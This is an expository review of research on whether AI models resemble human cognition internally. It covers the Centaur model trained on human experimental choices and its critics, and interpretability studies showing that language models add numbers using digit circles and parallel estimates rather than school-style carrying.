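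Interventions would be better evidence, and Mahner and colleagues tried one kind. They first showed that weighted sums of VGG-16's activations explained at least 75 percent of the variance in every dimension. They then altered photographs, for example by turning a white toilet black or making bottles more curved, and the dimensions mostly changed as their names suggested. This shows that the network's activations reflect these properties, but not that the network uses the dimensions to name objects. Deleting a dimension to see how a choice changes is even weaker evidence of such use, because it alters the researchers' list of weights rather than the network.

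When E and colleagues told the smallest Qwen3-VL which dimension best explained the human choice, its agreement with people fell from 53 to 49 percent, although Du and colleagues had suggested that directing a model's attention to the property people rely on would make its choices more human-like. Training the model on written explanations based on the 66 human dimensions raised agreement to 57 percent and made its internal activity more similar to human brain recordings. This shows that training can make a model's choices follow the human dimensions more closely, but not that the model used them beforehand.

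A direct test would change the activity inside the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) did this with concepts located in the models' activity rather than derived from their choices. Shifting the activity of Llama 3.1 from one concept towards another changed its answers much more effectively than shifts of the same size in random directions. The edits also spoiled 21 percent of the correct answers about a third concept. A similar experiment could be run on VGG-16, because Mahner and colleagues' regressions give a direction in its next-to-last layer for each dimension. If the network uses its "animal" dimension to recognize animals, removing that direction should make it worse at naming dogs but not trucks.

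## Centaur: a language model trained on human choices

The language model Centaur was trained directly on more than ten million human choices. VGG-16 learned to name photographs and ChatGPT learned mostly from ordinary text, so any agreement between their similarity judgments and people's was a by-product. If training a model to behave like people also gives it human-like internals, Centaur is a good place to look for them. It predicts people's choices in psychological experiments very well, but critics dispute how far the match extends, whether anything inside the model resembles human thought, and whether its predictions explain anything.

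### Training on ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, first assembled a dataset called Psych-101. It contains 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 experiments on memory, learning and decision-making. The researchers rewrote every experiment by hand as text. Each document contains the instructions and then one participant's whole session. In one experiment, participants learn which kinds of tree grow well in each of two gardens. Each line of the text describes a tree, the key the participant pressed to plant or reject it, and the resulting points.

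They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower set of data. Here the original weights stayed fixed, and the researchers added a small correction to each layer:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

X is the layer's input, Y is its output, and W is the fixed table of weights. L₁ and L₂ are new tables that training adjusts, and α sets the strength of the correction. L₁ has eight columns and L₂ has eight rows, so the correction passes through eight numbers. The new parameters amount to 0.15 percent of the original ones, or roughly ten for every choice in the dataset. Training took about five days on one processor. It went through the data once because longer training led to overfitting.

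Llama had originally learned to predict every next piece of text. During fine-tuning, errors counted only where the text recorded a human response. Centaur therefore learned to give as much probability as possible to what the participant did next, given the instructions and the session so far, but the training objective did not cover how people arrive at their choices.

### How well it predicts new people and new tasks

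The score for each choice is its negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. Lower scores are better. If a participant in the garden experiment plants a tree, a model that gave planting a probability of 0.8 scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22, and one that gave it 0.6 scores 0.51, so the first is better by 0.29. If the participant rejects the tree, the first model scores 1.61 and the second 0.92, because confident mistakes add more to the score. A model that guesses, giving each of two options a probability of 0.5, always scores 0.69.

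Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table shows average scores, where lower is better.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
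| Domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

The new cover story was for the two-step task. In the version Centaur was trained on, a participant chooses one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then makes a second choice there that may yield treasure. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. To test the new structure, the researchers used a task with three options, whereas the most similar experiments in Psych-101 had two.

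A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to the choice that a new participant made, compared with 56 percent for Llama. The difference of 0.14 between their scores is modest for one choice, but over 100 choices, Centaur would make the participant's actual sequence e¹⁴ (more than a million) times as probable as Llama would.

The cognitive models in the last column are formulas that psychologists developed for particular kinds of task. They have a few adjustable numbers, each with a psychological meaning. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, for instance, a person keeps an estimate V of how rewarding an option is and updates it after every outcome:

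new V = V + learning rate × (reward − V)

With an estimate of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.5, a reward of 1 raises the estimate to 0.75. Centaur beat such models in all but one experiment in Psych-101, though the comparison somewhat favored Centaur. Psychologists usually fit these models to each person separately, but here each model used the same parameters for everyone, while Centaur could adapt to an individual by reading the session so far. In the test with three options, the cognitive model had to use parameters fitted to a two-option task, so its score of 0.98 mainly shows that those parameters did not transfer.

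Centaur predicted choices in six further experiments outside its training data, including moral dilemmas and economic games. In one of them, which required long sequences of decisions, its advantage over Llama was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Overall, these results make it very unlikely that Centaur had merely memorized its training data.

### What the predictions depend on

A model can predict choices well without using much information about the task. People tend to repeat their last choice or to alternate, so their earlier choices alone help predict the next one. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models when Xie and Zhu gave it no task, and it did worse than those models on other tasks when they removed the earlier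 choices.

One of the original checks supports the same conclusion. In two experiments, Centaur exceeded the estimated noise ceiling, which is possible only because the usual estimate ignores links between one choice and the next. When Centaur predicted each choice without access to the others, it did no better than the cognitive models.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) of Zhejiang University altered the text for the four tasks on which Centaur had matched people best. One version removed the instructions but kept the record of the session. Another kept only the keys the participant had pressed. The third replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text contained. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives this order as "Please choose option A", but the published wording specifies J.

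Centaur did not follow the misleading instruction. With that instruction or with none, it still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. With only the keys, it did so on two of the four. It was significantly more accurate with the original text than with any altered version, so it does use the context. Liu and Ding conclude that it does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

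Their test of the misleading instruction is less convincing than it looks. Centaur has to predict what the participant will do, and the record below the instruction shows someone pressing other keys as well as J. A person predicting the next key might also decide that this participant was ignoring the instruction. When only the task instructions are missing, much of the task can still be inferred from the record, which includes the points that each choice earned or would have earned. The version with only the keys is better evidence, because a participant could not have done the task from the keys alone. So at least part of Centaur's success does not come from working through the task as the participant did.

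Centaur's choices still match people's, but this makes the match weaker evidence that they share a process. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute gave Live Science a similar assessment. Burr thought Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof but had not refuted the broader program, because they tested only four tasks and Centaur still did best with the full text. Binz and colleagues had not responded to Live Science's questions when it published.

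### Predicting a person and acting like one

Other critics question the behavioral match itself. In the tests so far, Centaur was always given the participant's real previous choices. A harder test is to have it generate a whole series of choices on its own, with each choice added to the text before it generates the next.

The difference matters because a very poor model of a person can be a good predictor. Suppose someone repeats their previous choice on 90 percent of trials and switches when the rewards change. A model that always assigns a 0.9 probability to repetition will score about 0.33 on this person, far better than guessing. But when the model generates its own choices, it will mostly repeat its previous choice and switch at random, regardless of the rewards.

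Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found signs of this problem in Centaur. In one task, the first of two options paid off 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent. After 50 trials, these chances swapped. People adapt to such a swap within several trials. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the first option to the end. Llama predicted the test choices less well than Centaur but switched more convincingly when it made choices on its own. The researchers generated the test choices with the Rescorla–Wagner model, so this part of the study compares Centaur with a theory of human learning, not directly with people.

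They used human data for the horizon task, where a participant has either one or six free choices between two options. People explore more when they have six, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur's own choices did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had earlier simulated the same task and found that Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. The two groups summarized the choices in different ways. Centaur could earn a similar total while exploring at the wrong times, but the findings about exploration are harder to reconcile, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

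In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101, participants must discover an unstated sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one. A model designed for the test also predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) reports that Centaur responded in wildly implausible ways to simple experimental manipulations and absurd instructions. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. In a news story for *Science*, O'Grady (2025) describes critics' complaints that it recalled far too many digits and responded at superhuman speed. People can usually repeat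 about seven digits. The reaction times are numbers that Centaur writes, not the time it takes to run, because the records for some experiments include how many milliseconds each participant took.

Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can simulate behavior in any experiment that can be described in words, so it is no defense of that claim to say that these tests lie outside what Centaur learned. That defense would be fair if they claimed only that Centaur models experiments like those in Psych-101.

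It is also unclear whether people and Centaur did the same experiments. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out that many participants saw colors or shapes on a screen, while Centaur read descriptions of them. Nobody has given people the written versions to see whether they would behave the same way.

### Evidence about Centaur's internals

The psychologist Russ Poldrack, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, called Centaur the first model to do all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject" in the New York Times story *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*. The scores above are the evidence for this claim as it applies to Centaur's choices. If he also meant the process behind those choices, the claim needs evidence from inside the model, which is much more limited.

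Binz and colleagues looked for it in two sets of fMRI recordings. The first came from 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task, with cover stories that Centaur had not seen. The researchers took the model's activity at several layers, before each choice and after each outcome, and reduced it to the directions that held 95 percent of its variance. They then used linear predictivity, fitting the coefficients separately for each participant and brain region on two blocks of scans and testing them on a third.

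Centaur's activity predicted the brain recordings better than Llama's at the layers compared (p ≤ 0.001). The size of the gain appears only in a graph, as a difference in correlation averaged over regions, without the usual correction for noise in the recordings. *TAMING THE CENTAUR(S) WITH LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) observes that the gain also shrinks in the deeper layers.

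Centaur predicted activity most accurately in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the hand participants had used to respond. Better prediction of choices could account for this result, because a model that predicts choices better will carry more information about the coming movement, whatever process it uses. Centaur also did better than Llama in the nucleus accumbens, where the original study had found responses to unexpected rewards. This result is more interesting, but a model must track rewards to predict these choices at all.

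The second set of recordings came from five people who read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner. The researchers used these recordings only to check whether fine-tuning on experiments had damaged Llama's existing ability to predict activity in the brain's language areas, and found that it had not. Predictions were best at around layer 20. Across all layers, Centaur's correlation with the recordings was higher than Llama's by 0.007 (95 percent confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), but the difference was not significant at any single layer. This is almost no evidence that learning from human choices improved the model's ability to predict brain activity.

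Orr and colleagues conclude that Centaur's activity contains only slightly more information useful for predicting brain activity, and that the overlap reflects the task. In Marr's terms, they take the overlap as evidence about the computational level and not about the algorithm. This seems right, because a person and a model doing the two-step task must both register which option came up and whether it was rewarded. A weighted sum of the model's activity can capture this shared information however differently the two systems use it.

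Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that similar brain results are easy to obtain. They gave general language models an example of brain activity in 14 regions and asked the models to write down predicted values for each region while doing the task. They report that the predictions were very similar to the human data, although nobody had trained these models on Psych-101. However, their method compares the pattern across regions at each decision. Some regions are usually more active than others, so a model can do well by repeating the typical pattern. Binz and colleagues measured how activity within a region varied over the session, where repeating a typical pattern would not help. Da Pelo and colleagues' result is a good reason to be cautious about correlations with brain data, but it doesn't explain away Centaur's gain.

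Da Pelo and colleagues' behavioral comparison has a similar weakness. They gave five general models written information about the two-step task's rewards, and the models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51. But the researchers estimated each model's choice probabilities by asking for each choice 150 times at a setting meant to make a model repeat its most likely answer, which is a doubtful way to measure those probabilities. When they removed information about the current trial's reward, the scores of the two models they retested rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about the level of guessing. If the models could look up the reward before choosing, they had information that participants lacked. Da Pelo and colleagues treat the comparison with Centaur as descriptive.

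Their main argument is independent of these experiments. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for explaining a machine's output by the theory that explains the same output in people. This is a mistake for any model, because different processes can produce the same behavior. They think it is especially tempting with Centaur because its training rewarded only agreement with people.

Binz and colleagues offer further evidence that bears on the process. People take longer over choices they are uncertain about, and Centaur's uncertainty, calculated from its choice probabilities, helped to account for people's response times better than Llama's did (87 percent of the variance against 75 percent). Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this adds little, because the uncertainty measure is calculated from the choice probabilities alone. A model that predicts choices better will tend to predict response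 times better too. Their reply is persuasive, since Centaur itself doesn't take longer over uncertain choices.

Da Pelo and colleagues also checked Centaur against four requirements from theories of how people do the two-step task. They concluded that it met only one, keeping the first choice available until the reward arrives. It lacked, in their view, step-by-step learning from feedback, a calculation of where each first choice is likely to lead, and a limited working memory. Centaur clearly lacks the memory limit, because it has access to the whole session word for word. The other two conclusions are less certain. Centaur's weights stay fixed during a session, but its activity can still change in response to feedback in the text. Only examining that activity could settle whether it represents where each spaceship usually goes. Binz and colleagues list such an examination as future work,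 so the evidence for and against human-like internals is still indirect.

### Prediction and explanation

The third objection from Bowers and colleagues is that predicting behavior does not explain it, and they regard explanatory theories as the main goal of cognitive science. This objection would apply even if Centaur's behavior were perfectly human. Orr and colleagues add that an explanation has to name mechanisms, such as a memory that fades or a learning rule that strengthens rewarded actions. Such a theory also rules out some results. For example, no serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. Orr and colleagues expect Centaur would reproduce that pattern as readily as the real one if its training data contained it. Its success with human data is therefore little evidence for any particular mechanism.

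They see the same problem when the model fails. A wrong prediction could be due to the training data, the fine-tuning method, the transformer design or any of 70 billion parameters, and none of these corresponds to a claim about the mind. This is what their title means. They grant that Centaur could be useful for practical predictions of behavior, and they praise Psych-101.

A scientific tool can be useful without explaining what it predicts. Namazova and colleagues compare Centaur with AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins without modeling how they fold. A model that reliably behaved like a participant could help psychologists try out experiments before running them, even if nobody understood it, but Namazova and colleagues object that Centaur does not yet behave reliably enough for this. Binz and colleagues also claim that prediction can guide researchers to a better explanation,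 and they tested this in a case study.

In the experiment they chose, people see four experts' ratings of two products and decide which product is better. Each rating is positive (1) or negative (0), and the experts are right 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time. The original study considered three strategies: weighting each rating by the expert's accuracy, counting all ratings equally, or following the most accurate expert who rates the two products differently, which psychologists call "take the best".

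Binz and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in writing, to generate explanations of the participants' choices. One explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the best expert only to break a tie. Written as a formula, this strategy fitted the choices better than the original three. It scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, which combines the total prediction error with a penalty for adjustable parameters, while Centaur scored 72.5. Lower scores are better, so the choices were evidently more predictable than the formula implied.

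The researchers then inspected the ten choices on which Centaur had the greatest advantage. In all of them, the participant had picked the product that had fewer positive ratings but was approved by a better expert. In one, product A had the ratings 1, 0, 0, 1 and product B had 0, 1, 1, 1, and the participant chose A. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a mixture of equal weighting and take the best, in which a parameter σ sets the share of take the best. The table shows how each strategy scores the two products, using σ = 0.9 as an example.

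| Strategy | Weights of the four experts | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by accuracy | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.50 | 2.10 |
| Equal weighting | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Take the best | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| Mixture | 1, 0.55, 0.33, 0.21 | 1.21 | 1.09 |

The mixture scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and a person can read it in one line. This answers the charge that prediction contributes nothing to explanation. Researchers could use Centaur's predictions to identify which choices a better theory should be able to predict, even though the experiment had fewer than 100 participants, too few to train a separate model. But they found the mixture by comparing predictions, without looking inside Centaur. The mixture's success therefore provides no evidence that Centaur represents the ratings in this way. Similarly, in the simulations of similarity judgments, the best-fitting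 network was often not the one that had produced the data.

The interpretation of the mixture is also less certain than its fit. Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two simple strategies rather than adding up weighted ratings, but the mixture is also a weighted sum, as its row in the table shows. It differs from the first strategy only by giving the better experts more of the weight, so someone who trusted them more than their accuracy warranted would make the same choices. The data are evidence against the weights 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but we cannot tell from them whether a person is mixing two strategies or using one. Records of which ratings people look at, and in what order, might distinguish the two explanations. Orr and colleagues criticize the tests of Centaur for leaving out this kind of evidence, including eye tracking and people's spoken reports of their reasoning.

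## Addition in language models: right answers by an unfamiliar method

Researchers have not yet traced how Centaur makes a choice, but they have traced how other language models do a simpler task, adding two numbers. Correct sums are weak evidence of the method used, but schools teach a standard one, so it is fairly clear what a human-like method would look like. To add 36 and 59, a pupil adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9, which gives 95. The models in these studies mostly seem to use a different method, and researchers have been able to read much of it.

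### Two paths to 95

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by working out the approximate size of the answer and its last digit in parallel. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92, while features for a final 6 and a final 9 activate a feature for sums that end in 5. Together these give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

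In this account, the size estimate makes carrying unnecessary. The last digit alone would leave 85, 95 and 105 as candidates, and an estimate of 92 is close enough to select 95. An estimate of 89 would be closer to 85, which would make the answer 10 too low.

The feature for 6 and 9 resembles an entry in the addition table that pupils memorize. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain why a network needs such entries. Suppose a unit receives one signal that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second, and is active when their total s is positive. Then

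s(1, 4) + s(2, 3) = s(1, 3) + s(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four signals. A unit that is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, although those sums are not 5. No single unit can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, so the network needs an intermediate step, and features for particular combinations of digits provide it.

Haiku also uses its feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 outside arithmetic exercises. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in academic references. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

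### How researchers traced the paths

A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position. Single MLP neurons are hard to read because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for Haiku's MLPs, made of 30 million artificial features. Training minimized

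reconstruction error + λ × penalty on active features

The penalty leaves an average of 235 features active at each position, which are easier to label than neurons. To label the ones involved in addition, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a grid, with one number on each axis. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for a final 6 appears as evenly spaced stripes. They then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others, drew the result as a graph and removed the weaker parts.

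The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers had to test it on Haiku itself. They set groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Doing this to the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Doing the same to the features for a final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The account correctly predicted that the tens digit would stay the same, but did not reliably predict the new last digit.

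No single figure measures how much of the computation this method captures. In Haiku, the features failed to reproduce 21.7 percent of the MLPs' output, by a normalized measure of error. In a smaller 18-layer test model, the substitute predicted the same next piece of text as the original half the time, on prompts that the original got right without being very confident. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model moves information from one position to another. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and a person needs a few hours to understand the result. The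 untraced part could therefore include something like carrying, but the interventions show that the size path and the last-digit path affect the answer.

### The model's own explanation

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. They traced the sum in this longer conversation too and found the same features as before. The reply was roughly right about adding the 6 and the 9, but nothing in the graph corresponded to carrying the 1 or adding the tens digits.

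Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations of addition by people who had learned to carry, and a model that predicts text well will learn to write similar ones. The text does not show how a network should get from "36 + 59 =" to "95" in one pass through its layers, so the model had to learn a method for that separately. Nothing required the explanation to match that method, so Haiku could give a human-like explanation that did not describe its own computation.

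Other models do seem to represent carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines models that add several long numbers. In these models, internal states that lead to the same digit form separate groups depending on the carry from the column to the right.

Models' errors on long sums also resemble those of pupils, but may have a different cause. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) attributes most of the errors of three 2025 models to misaligning the numbers or carrying wrongly in columns where the digits add up to 9 or 10. Together these accounted for 87.9 percent of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 percent by GPT-5 and 92.4 percent by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pupils make both kinds of mistake, but a pupil who forgets to carry could do so just as easily when the digits add up to 15. Errors that cluster at 9 and 10 would make more sense if the model estimated whether a column reaches 10 and was sometimes slightly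 off. *Close enough?* (2026) describes earlier research that supports this for ten-digit sums, where noise pushed an internal carry signal across a boundary and made a digit wrong by one. So if a model does represent a carry, it may do so as a graded quantity rather than the definite 1 that a pupil writes above the next column.

### Numbers as positions on circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three open models with six to eight billion parameters, starting with how they represent single numbers. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5 percent of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 percent.

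In GPT-J, the activity for a number changes steadily along one direction as the number grows. In other directions it repeats every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined these patterns, together with a slower one that repeats every 100, in one formula for the activity h that represents a number a:

h(a) = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)] with a cosine and a sine for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

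B(a) is a list of nine numbers, and C is a table of coefficients that converts them into the activity of a whole layer. Each cosine-sine pair gives a position on a circle, at an angle of 360° × a/T. The circle for T = 10 is like a clock face with ten hours, on which 6, 36 and 96 share a position. A circle combined with a straight line makes a spiral, or helix, so the researchers call the arrangement a generalized helix.

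Adding two numbers then means adding their angles on each circle, like turning a clock hand forward. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. The positions and angles for 36 + 59 are as follows.

| Circle | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0 (0°) | 1 (180°) | 1 (180°) | odd |
| T = 5 | 1 (72°) | 4 (288°) | 0 (0°) | multiple of 5 |
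| T = 10 | 6 (216°) | 9 (324°) | 5 (180°) | ends in 5 |
| T = 100 | 36 (129.6°) | 59 (212.4°) | 95 (342°) | ends in 95 |

On the circle for T = 10, the angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°. The full turn corresponds to the 1 that a pupil would carry, but it doesn't change the final position on the circle.

The model would have to read the circle for T = 100 precisely to get the answer from it alone, because 94 and 95 are only 3.6° apart on it. An uncertainty of 15° in either direction would leave every answer from 91 to 99 possible. Neighboring numbers are 36° apart on the circle for T = 10, so it can pick out 95 from that range. Haiku combines a rough size with an exact last digit in much the same way. The straight-line part of the helix can separate 95 from 195, which has the same position on all four circles.

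In GPT-J, attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for the two numbers to the position of the equals sign. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into the answer.

To check that the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a different sum, such as 20 + 59, and replaced the activity for 20 with what the formula gives for 36. They then measured how much this raised the model's internal score for 95. At the most effective layer, inserting the real activity raised the score by 8.34 on average, and inserting the formula's version raised it by 7.21, or 86 percent as much. Keeping only the nine directions in which the activity varies most raised it by 6.13, so here too the largest signals were not quite the ones that mattered. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so flexibility alone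 doesn't explain the formula's success.

There are gaps in this account. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs combine the two helices with a trigonometric identity,

cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

but they could not isolate this step in the model. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. And on three other tasks (whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation), the directions of greatest variance did better than the helix, so these models probably represent something about numbers that the formula leaves out.

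### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 into February. The study came largely from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Researchers had already found that language models arrange the months on a circle in calendar order, which would look familiar to most people. The model could have used the more obvious method of moving six places around that circle.

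The best evidence comes from moving activity between prompts. When the researchers took the activity that represents the sum in 6 + 8 and inserted it at layer 18 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. They also inserted activity from the question about August into an ordinary sum. In more than 60 percent of these transfers, the model gave the expected number (14 in this example) or that number plus 100. It never gave a month. Month 9 and month 21 are both September, but the transfers produced 9 in one case and 21 in the other. So at this stage the activity represents a number that the model has not yet converted into a month.

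The transfers also helped to explain some of the model's mistakes, in which it added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. Llama got "twenty months after October" wrong, for example, but its activity could still contain the correct sum, 30. Among the month questions it answered incorrectly, the correct sum was present in 63 percent of transfers.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent. Switching off all the other neurons in the MLP instead reduced it only to 86 percent. The model uses largely the same neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. These neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. No group has a period of 12 for months or 7 for weekdays.

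The researchers also steered the model by setting these circles to a different sum. "Four months after March" normally leads to 7 and then to July, so moving the circles to 6 should change the answer to June. Such changes generally worked, even though the researchers had located the circles using only plain addition. But they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, which might affect later layers in ways that ordinary activity does not. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* mentions this scaling in a footnote and calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The transfers between prompts and the removal of neurons are stronger evidence, the transfers because they use activity at its natural strength. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they have not worked out how it gets from 14 to February.

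These results are a reason for caution about representational similarity, because they show that a model can arrange items as people do without using that arrangement to reason about them. RSA might well find the same circle of months in Llama and in people's minds, since Llama does have one at the position of the word "August". But at the position where the model forms the sum, a circle of months does not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. The results are more reassuring about Kumar and colleagues' concern that representations are fractured, because Llama uses one mechanism for four tasks that it could have learned separately.

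### One algorithm or many rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the Clock. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, and they argue that models rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. They found neither an algorithm nor a store of memorized sums.

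Researchers examined the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of 158 as the answer to 226 − 68. Other neurons respond when a number is even or lies in a certain range. The researchers could match 91 percent of the important neurons to such rules. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. The answer comes from the combined small effects of many rules.

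Both studies included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so their different conclusions do not come from studying different kinds of model. The conclusions differ mostly because Nikankin and colleagues described the neurons one at a time, while Kantamneni and Tegmark described what they produce together. Among Llama's 28 neurons, one responds when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and another when two even numbers give an even sum. Each looks like a rule of thumb about odd and even numbers, but they push the activity in opposite directions, so together they set the position on the circle for T = 2. Similarly, the combined output of the neurons with a period of 5 points to the right place on the circle for T = 5.

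Ameisen and colleagues did not start by assuming either theory, and they found support for both. Many of the features they identified in Haiku act as separate rules of thumb, and together they amount to a precise and an imprecise version of the Clock. But some important features, such as one for numbers that begin with 9, do not fit on any circle.

Whether the rules are orderly enough to count as an algorithm remains in dispute. For sums of numbers below 100, the evidence favors the circles. A formula with nine components recovers most of the effect of the real activity, and neurons that add plain numbers also add hours and months, which a loose collection of rules gives no reason to expect. For other operations, Nikankin and colleagues may be closer to the truth. About 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and the helix did poorly on multiplication and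 division. They also found that problems the model got wrong activated at least as many relevant rules as problems it got right, but the rules contributed less to the correct answer. An exact procedure would not fail this way, though a noisy version of the Clock could.

The method is readable in the sense that a person can describe one of the circles as "the last digit of the sum" and predict roughly what will happen if someone changes it. But the same activity in GPT-J is a list of 4,096 numbers with no obvious meaning, and researchers looking for the steps of the school method could easily have missed the method the model uses. They looked for repeating patterns partly because small networks trained on remainders were already known to use circles. Failing to find a human method in a model is therefore poor evidence that the model has no readable method.

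Arithmetic is an unusually favorable case for interpreting a network's internal representations. Mathematicians had worked with remainders for centuries before anyone looked for them in a network, and researchers could test 10,000 sums with known answers. Nobody has a comparable vocabulary for what makes an apology sincere. The method also has parallels in ordinary arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits repeat every 10, 100 and so on. A person adding 36 and 59 in their head might well notice that the answer must be a little under 36 + 60.

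### People also misreport their methods

Haiku's mistaken explanation would be weaker evidence that it differs from people if people could not explain their own thinking either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews many experiments that suggest they often cannot. In one, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions then shifted towards the essays. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinions and apparently had not noticed any change. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people usually explain a response by naming a plausible cause, and are right when that happens to be the real one. Lindsey and colleagues give a similar account of Haiku, which also produced a plausible explanation of how to add.

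*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar comparison with experiments on choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps the option a person chose for the one they rejected. Many people then explain a choice they never made. But their reports are not pure invention. In a related 2021 experiment, people's reports depended on both internal evidence about their decision and outside feedback, and false feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak.

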